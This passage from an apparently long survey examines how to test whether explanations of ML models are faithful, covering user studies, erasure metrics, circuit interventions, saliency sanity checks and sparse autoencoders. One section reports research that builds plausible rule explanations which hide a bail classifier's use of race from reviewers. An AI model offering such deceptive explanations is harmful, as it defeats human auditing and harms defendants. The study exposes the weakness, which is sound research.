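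The researchers knew that this loss of trust was appropriate because they had built the classifier to depend on snow. They had also seen its predictions follow the presence of snow or a light background in 60 further pictures, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The study had no comparison group that only looked at the pictures twice, so some students might have become more suspicious anyway, but a second look is unlikely to account for the whole change.

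The more important limitation is that every explanation correctly identified the classifier's fault. A method that highlighted the background of every photograph, whatever the classifier did, would presumably have reduced trust just as much. The researchers therefore tested faithfulness separately, without people. They trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME, the paper's method, recovered more than 90% of these words on average.

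They also showed explanations of the two religion classifiers to crowd workers, 100 for each way of producing and selecting the explanations. The workers were generally good at choosing the classifier that did better on websites. They did best with LIME but also did well with a cruder method, which removes words one at a time until the prediction changes and had recovered far fewer of the known words in the separate test. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different kinds of classifiers, but it suggests that people can choose well with fairly inaccurate explanations.

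A true explanation does not always expose a fault, even to professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had introduced several problems into the data. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for 10% of the high earners, so the model's predictions rose sharply at that age. Some participants used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and could view the curves directly. The others used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

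Participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues on average, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One participant saw the peak at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve accurately showed the fault that the participant needed to find, but the participant treated it as a discovery about income.

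The students in the husky study were asked directly about trust and had seen two revealing mistakes, which probably mattered. Kaur and colleagues' participants had a larger task, and the faults in it were less obvious. Some also trusted the tools because other people used them, and one said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

### False explanations that readers accept

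Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tools' real output. The rest saw deliberately unfaithful explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, though there may have been a difference too small for the survey to detect. People who saw the scrambled explanations were less confident in the model, even though both groups saw the same one. Some of them seem to have noticed that something was odd and blamed the model.

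This is what we would expect from the trust argument. A reader who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the model is strange or the explanation is false. Readers may also misunderstand what an explanation claims. In the survey, only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe what the score meant in explanations of individual predictions, and 1.9% could for the model-wide charts. People with more machine learning experience tended to be less confident in the explanations and the models, and less willing to deploy the models.

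An explanation can also make a bad model look good. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students most often chose to exclude race and gender and to include previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender, ignored previous jail terms and missed court dates, and was right for 83.28% of defendants in the test data. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

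They also generated three rule-based explanations, each of which nearly always gave the same answer as the classifier. In the next stage, 41 of the 47 students each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The classifier's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
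| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' reasons suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender, which was sensible and would have led them to the right answer if the explanations had been faithful.

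The explanations could leave out race and still match the classifier because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case, in which two features are always equal. Suppose the model gives a positive answer whenever the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation applies the same rule to the first feature. The explanation matches the model on every case in the data, even though it uses a feature that the model ignores. The judge can therefore be misled about race even when the explanations have a high rate of agreement with the classifier.

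The researchers also let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the classifier, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The group is too small to show much, but the result makes sense, since the students could now ask about what worried them.

### Wrong predictions with explanations attached

Unlike someone deciding whether to deploy a model, a user of its predictions has to accept or reject each one, and an explanation might help this user notice errors. Many studies had reported that people made better decisions with explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI scored 87.0%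 alone. People could improve in such a study just by agreeing with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, with 1,626 participants and around 100 in each condition. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right and earned more for correct answers.

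For beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The other two tasks also showed no significant gain from explanations over confidence alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating a team's advantage over its members as one sign that the team is reliable. By that standard, the teams here did well without explanations.

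Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The averages conceal these opposing effects. Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's wrong answers raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. Showing arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with its doubtful answers less often, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

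*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem with explanations of image classifiers. The researchers ran 19 studies with 950 participants to test Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of an image with patches learned from training images. Participants saw a prediction and its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

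| Method and type of image | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, bird species | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, bird species | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, general objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, general objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every row, although a few of these figures are close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance. For Grad-CAM on birds, people believed right predictions only about five percentage points more often than wrong ones. If a classifier were right 80% of the time, knowing that such a reader believed a prediction would raise its chance of being right only to about 81%.

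Kim and colleagues also showed people four possible predictions at once, each with an explanation, and asked which was correct, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, people scored 71.2% when the classifier was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong. The heat maps therefore contained some useful information, but people could not use it when the classifier was wrong and they needed to overrule it.

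The participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that designers have reason to build interpretable systems if clinicians prefer them, since clinicians might otherwise not use AI at all. That may be true, but the preference is not evidence that the explanations are faithful or help clinicians catch mistakes.

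These studies appeared between 2016 and 2022, and most of them used highlighted words, heat maps or charts. Readers now often get explanations in fluent prose from a language model and can ask it questions. The small follow-up with law students gives some reason to hope that asking questions helps. But prose can supply a convincing reason for almost any answer, and the AI judges in the 2026 experiment described earlier also accepted wrong answers more readily when they came with plausible explanations. The percentages from the older studies may not hold for prose explanations, and could be too high or too low.

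### What readers' performance measures

Studies of this kind can measure how much people rely on a model, how well they do a task with its help, and how often they spot its errors. All three matter, and measuring them well requires people. But a method can do well on all three with unfaithful explanations, or badly with faithful ones, and the experiments above include examples of both.

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the researchers wrote some of the explanations by picking, for each review, a short, convincing phrase in favour of each answer. The model's prediction and confidence determined which of these phrases people saw, but the model played no part in picking them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw these explanations and people who saw ones that LIME generated from the model. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher's explanations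 found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Explanations can therefore lead to good performance and high ratings without containing any information about which words the model used.

BagNet is an example of the opposite. It makes one heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map, and predicts the class with the highest total. The maps therefore show which regions count towards each class about as faithfully as heat maps can. Kim and colleagues showed people four maps of a bird and asked which class the model had predicted, which only required finding the most intense map. Participants chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps were probably too similar to compare by eye.

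Asking people to predict the model's output comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it isn't enough. A law student who followed the most misleading set of bail rules would predict the classifier's answer correctly for 98.2% of defendants. But the student would also conclude that changing a defendant's race could not change the answer, when for some defendants it would. To find those defendants, someone would have to change the recorded race and run the classifier again.

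## Tests that replace the human judge, and why they disagree

A counterfactual experiment changes one thing in the input or the model and measures whether the output changes. It does not depend on a reader's opinion or on prior knowledge of how the model works, so it seems to avoid the circularity of judging by plausibility. Many tests of explanations use such experiments. Their scores are proxy metrics, which evaluators use in place of faithfulness when the ground truth is unknown. The same explanation can score well on one proxy metric and badly on another, often because the two metrics test different claims.

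### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed tests of faithfulness and found that they rest on three assumptions about a model's reasoning:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation that is itself a small model is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the original's.
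- **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An evaluator can therefore alter the input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and check that the explanation does too.
- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. An evaluator can then erase the parts that a heat map ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or erase the lowest and expect it to stay.

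Jacovi and Goldberg describe researchers' assumptions but leave open whether they are sound, and none of them holds in general. The assumption that the same answers come from the same reasoning fails for 36 plus 59, where carrying the 1 and Claude's parallel paths both give 95. The prediction assumption fails for a lending model that applies one set of rules below the age of 25 and another from 25 onwards. It might refuse a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old born a week apart for different reasons, and a faithful explanation would have to change between them. The linearity assumption fails whenever features work in combination, which is very common in neural networks.

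### Keeping the selected words or deleting them

The best-known erasure tests are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let s(x) be the score that a model gives its predicted class on input x, and let R be the set of features that an explanation selects. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features alone are enough to support the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, since it means removing those features weakens the prediction.

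Suppose a spam filter scores a message 1 if it meets a certain rule and 0 otherwise. One message contains both "prize" and "winner", and the explanation of its score names only "prize".

| The filter's rule | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "prize" or "winner" | 0 | 0 |
| "prize" and "winner" | 1 | 1 |

Under the "or" rule, "prize" alone is enough to flag the message, so the explanation is fully sufficient. If "prize" is deleted, the message is still flagged because it contains "winner", so the explanation is not at all comprehensive. Under the "and" rule, the two results are reversed. An explanation that named both words would get the top score on both tests under either rule, but so would one that named every word in the message. Evaluators must therefore limit the length of explanations, and with a limit of one word the tests conflict.

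A third test, infidelity, uses the numbers in a heat map and not just the features it ranks highest. It treats the map φ as a prediction of how far the score will fall when someone subtracts a change I from the input, and it averages the squared error over many changes:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

If the evaluator deletes only one word at a time, the best map for the "or" filter gives both words a score of zero, since deleting either one leaves the message flagged. If the evaluator also deletes both words at once, no map can fit perfectly, because the two zeros would have to add up to 1.

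All three tests also run the model on kinds of input that may not have appeared in its training data, such as sentences with words missing. The score might then fall because the input is damaged, not because those particular words are gone.

### One model, three best explanations

Shanklin and colleagues construct a single example to prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They call this "rank non-equivalence".

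The model has four features and scores 20 when all are present. Deleting feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features are present, the model scores 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three heat maps are candidate explanations of the score of 20, and the erasure tests use each map's top two features.

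| Map's scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores better on one test. The first map gives the exact effect of deleting each single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others, because feature 1 matters mainly together with features 3 and 4. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how often they happen with real models.

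To find out why the tests disagree, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures the fall in the model's score for one altered input. Another test, AOPC, averages such falls over a series of inputs made by removing the highest-ranked regions one after another.

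Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement will not make the tests agree, because the tests' formulas define different quantities. A list of highlighted words does not specify what claim is being made, so an evaluator has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's purpose. Their argument seems right for heat maps and selected words, the only forms of explanation they consider.

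### Reasons for refusing credit

They try the idea on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the "principal reasons" for these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile by switching the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order and averaging each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default. The notice names the factors with the largest averages.

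The result depends on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. One method in the official guidance similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published example uses a much stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

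Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments and recent credit enquiries independently raise them by 3 and 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons will name late payments and enquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

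Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any credit. The "and" and "or" filters raised the same difficulty, but here it affects a borrower. The law requires accurate reasons but does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the aim of helping applicants is a reason against the bank's ranking but does not determine what should replace it. An auditor can therefore use their framework to identify which choices need a defence, and would be wise to ask for that defence before seeing which reasons each choice produces.

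### Changing the model from the inside

Deleting words tests claims about the input, but researchers can also test claims about the steps inside a network by intervening on those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both explanations are plausible and fit the answer.

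The researchers trained a more readable replacement model, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude's computation. They used it to graph which features influence which others, and treated the graph as a hypothesis. According to the graph, suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features but have little effect on the features for saying a capital. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude itself, both predictions held, and Claude named other state capitals.

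They then swapped in "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect this answer. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the explanation to the results. They report that Claude uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

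This kind of test is the strongest substitute for known answers because it checks a specific, surprising prediction from the explanation against the original model. Šekrst and Geld call the Dallas case the best available standard, but point out that the swapped features belong to the replacement model, which may not divide up the computation as Claude does. Lindsey and colleagues add that their procedure guarantees some internal effects in advance, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

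A successful intervention also doesn't show which internal direction the model normally uses. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* examines steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proves that, under realistic conditions, many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. Further assumptions, such as sparsity, can single out one vector, but researchers then have to show that those assumptions hold.

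### What it means to remove a component

Most tests of circuits remove components instead of swapping them. Researchers disable everything outside the circuit to see whether the model can still do the task, then disable the circuit to see whether the model fails. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales the results so that a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. It calls the first score "faithfulness" and the second "completeness". These are sufficiency and comprehensiveness applied to a network's internal components.

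These scores can diverge too. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four language models use to handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. Disrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections pushed the faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model, although the circuits that could do the task alone were often large. A circuit can need many connections to do a task and still fail when only a few are disrupted, so a short list of necessary connections and a long list of sufficient ones can both be correct.

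Researchers who disable a component must also choose what to replace its output with. Many use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Other options are the component's average output, its output on an altered prompt, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's errors.

The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit passes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for the "docstring" task by replacing everything outside them with values from altered prompts. With average values instead, the circuits in two language models scored 0.00, while a circuit in a third still scored 0.92. The circuits that withstood a change of method generally kept most of the network. This is awkward because people want small circuits, and testing a small circuit means replacing nearly all of the network.

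Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends treating every such score as an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. Once researchers have specified the claim, they can use ordinary statistics to work out how precise the score is. By Asiaee's simplest bound, about 740 random tests are enough to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if researchers set the number of tests in advance. But more tests cannot reconcile a score of 0.00 under one method with a high score under another, because the methods measure different things.

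### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the method is fixed and a circuit scores perfectly, other circuits may score just as well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of circuit research make explanations identifiable. They used networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One of these networks was trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

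They first followed the common strategy of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. In the "exclusive or" network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The circuits had on average 535.8 valid interpretations each as systems of logic gates, or roughly 45,500 explanations of one simple function. They also tried the reverse, starting with an algorithm and searching for parts of the network that implement it. This gave 159 mappings, all of which passed tests by intervention. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and they found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on handwritten digits.

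Many of these circuits may be minor variations on each other, and preferring the smallest would remove some of them. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for small size. It also gives an example in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images under a symmetry of the model, so simplicity gives no reason to choose between them.

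Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to the ones they have found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised overlap with circuits that its search had already found, and this turned up largely distinct circuits that supported the same task. It argues that they are all active in normal use and are not merely backups. Beating chance does not show that a circuit is unique. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but several distinct circuits could all do that. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) states that beating chance in its own test does not make a set of components minimal or unique.

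Comparisons between models are also fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained versions of one network to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary version with one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The ten top-ranked attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, overlapped heavily between the two versions. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them ranked in the top ten. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

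Some of their findings were better supported. Circuits for proofs that combined two rules contained components that the circuits for either rule alone lacked. In one of the networks with many zero weights, removing these extra components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule proofs. This is evidence about what the components do, whether or not other circuits exist.

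Papers on circuits seldom make this distinction explicit. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that validating an explanation is not the same as identifying it. They examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to single out its causal explanation. Two human coders checked 30 papers, and their results pointed the same way, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

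### An impossibility theorem for heat maps

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on feature attribution methods with two desirable properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both widely used, have these properties. The paper shows that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

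A case with one feature shows why completeness is not enough. Suppose two credit models use only an applicant's savings, and both give 0 points for no savings and 10 points for $10,000. The first model's score rises steadily. The second model's score rises to 20 at $5,000 and then falls, passing 10 at $10,000. With no savings as the baseline, a complete method must give savings an attribution of 10 in both models. An applicant with $10,000 who wants to know whether saving a little more would help gets the same explanation for both, even though it would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

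The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on most models people use. Since the two properties don't guarantee that a method works, a user needs other evidence that it works for their model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the spam filter, scoring "prize" and "winner" together would avoid having to divide the credit between them.

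### Explanations for a stated question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. Answering the applicant's question takes one more run, with savings set to $10,100. They find that querying the model directly can outperform complicated attribution methods for such questions.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply to their own result, that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it predicts the model's behavior and lets people change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contrasts this pragmatic view with a realist one, on which a network implements a particular algorithm and the evidence must single it out. On the pragmatic view, someone who only wants to know whether Claude's answer depends on an intermediate step about Texas can accept the Sacramento result, even if several circuits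 could carry that step.

This is a good reply when the question is narrow enough to test. If 85 circuits imply the same answer, nobody needs to choose between them. If they imply different answers, researchers can use the difference to choose the next experiment. The reply is weaker for a question such as whether a bail model would ever use race. That question includes untested defendants, and two explanations that make the same predictions for every experiment so far may make different predictions for those defendants. A passing score is then reassuring only if the test has a record of detecting false explanations, and researchers can build that record only on models whose workings they already know.

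## Controls in which there is nothing to find

The simplest network with known workings is one that has learned nothing, and it can serve as a negative control. If a method produces a convincing account of what this network has learned, the account must be false. The method's equally convincing account of a trained network is therefore poor evidence about that network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts a famous example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. For example, if a scan covers 10,000 small regions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck,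 about 500 will pass.

The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, a language model, with every weight set at random. When the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A correction for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations. The correction does not help in harder cases, where a method does much better than guessing but no better on a trained network than on a random one.

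For those cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with random ones directly. Researchers run the method on the trained network and record its score, then run it on B copies with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05.

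### Heat maps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of control to heat maps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a method that still produces the same map does not show what the trained network learned.

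The two methods that passed were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and draws cleaner pictures. It gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any model.

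In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake some maps from such a network for legitimate ones.

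The first objection, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), came before the paper was complete and responded to an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They traced the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis, which ignored whether each pixel's score was positive or negative and counted pixels that the method always scores as zero because of the chosen baseline. After they corrected both, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

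The full paper compares the maps with and without their signs. With signs, the correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Without them, the maps stay similar, and a person can still make out the bird. Integrated Gradients therefore responds to the weights, but a reader looking at its maps might not notice. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights.

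*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes the similarity between trained and random networks' maps to the choice of task. In a picture of one digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so both networks might reasonably produce similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits and trained one classifier to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each classifier, and neither map looked like the random network's. It also did well on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the model.

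Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation. Some networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer, and in one of these the scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated after a layer was randomised. These are good reasons why maps may stay similar when part of a network is random, but they do not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the whole network was random.

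Binder and colleagues also found a more basic problem, which is that pure noise gets a nearly perfect result on this test because two unrelated patterns of noise have almost no similarity. A method with noisy maps therefore has an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking on the randomisation test.

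Suppose a program uses a network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then draws a random heat map. Changing any weight changes the whole map, so the program passes every randomisation test, even though its maps contain no information about how the network classifies anything. A control can discredit a method or a score, but it cannot show that an explanation is correct. It measures how often one kind of false explanation gets a good result, and there are many other kinds.

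### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have run similar controls on SAEs, which they use mainly on language models. The motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It can do this by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at once. SAEs are meant to recover these directions from the activations.

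For an activation x, the SAE first computes a list of feature strengths z, and then a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a table of learned weights, adds a constant, and applies a function f that sets most of the strengths to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each of the directions d₁ to d_m by its strength, then adds the results together with another constant. In one typical case, x has 2,304 numbers and the dictionary has 73,728 directions, of which about 160 are active at a time.

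In the standard design, training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it penalises the SAE for using many features, and λ determines how heavily. Other designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations.

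This loss does not depend on whether a direction means anything or whether the network uses it. Researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs activations from few features will have to contain the directions the network uses. They usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

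### Language models as labellers and graders

Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they collected up to 15 passages on which it was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short label describing what the passages had in common. They then gave the label to a second copy of the model, along with 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not, and asked it to identify the ones that did. The label's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

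This automates a human reader's search through a list of examples for a meaning that makes sense. Grading the label against the feature's real activity is better than asking whether the label sounds right, but a good grade does not show that the network uses the feature or learned it in training.

A label with a good grade may also fail on other text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found single neurons in BERT that spuriously appeared to encode a concept. A neuron's top-activating sentences suggested one meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. A grader that tested a label based on the first dataset using only passages from that dataset could have given it full marks.

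### Good labels for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether labels would score worse if the language model had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on several random versions of those models. In one version, all the weights were random. Another randomised everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the input. A third used the weights from before training began.

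A stricter control gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The vector for "river" in one sentence was then unrelated to its vector in the next, so there was no regularity for a label to describe.

A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and graded the labels. For the largest model tested, the labels scored about as well on the random versions as on the trained one, and only those for the stricter control scored near chance. For the smallest models, labels scored lower on the random versions. Earlier work on single-layer transformers also found that label scores separated trained models from random ones, so the failure to separate them seems to depend on model size.

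Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and here the trained and random models differed. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. "Active on the word 'river'" and "active in descriptions of a journey home" could both be accurate labels with high scores, but only the second would suggest that the model had learned much. Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores do not reveal this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

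### SAEs tested on 3,200 known features

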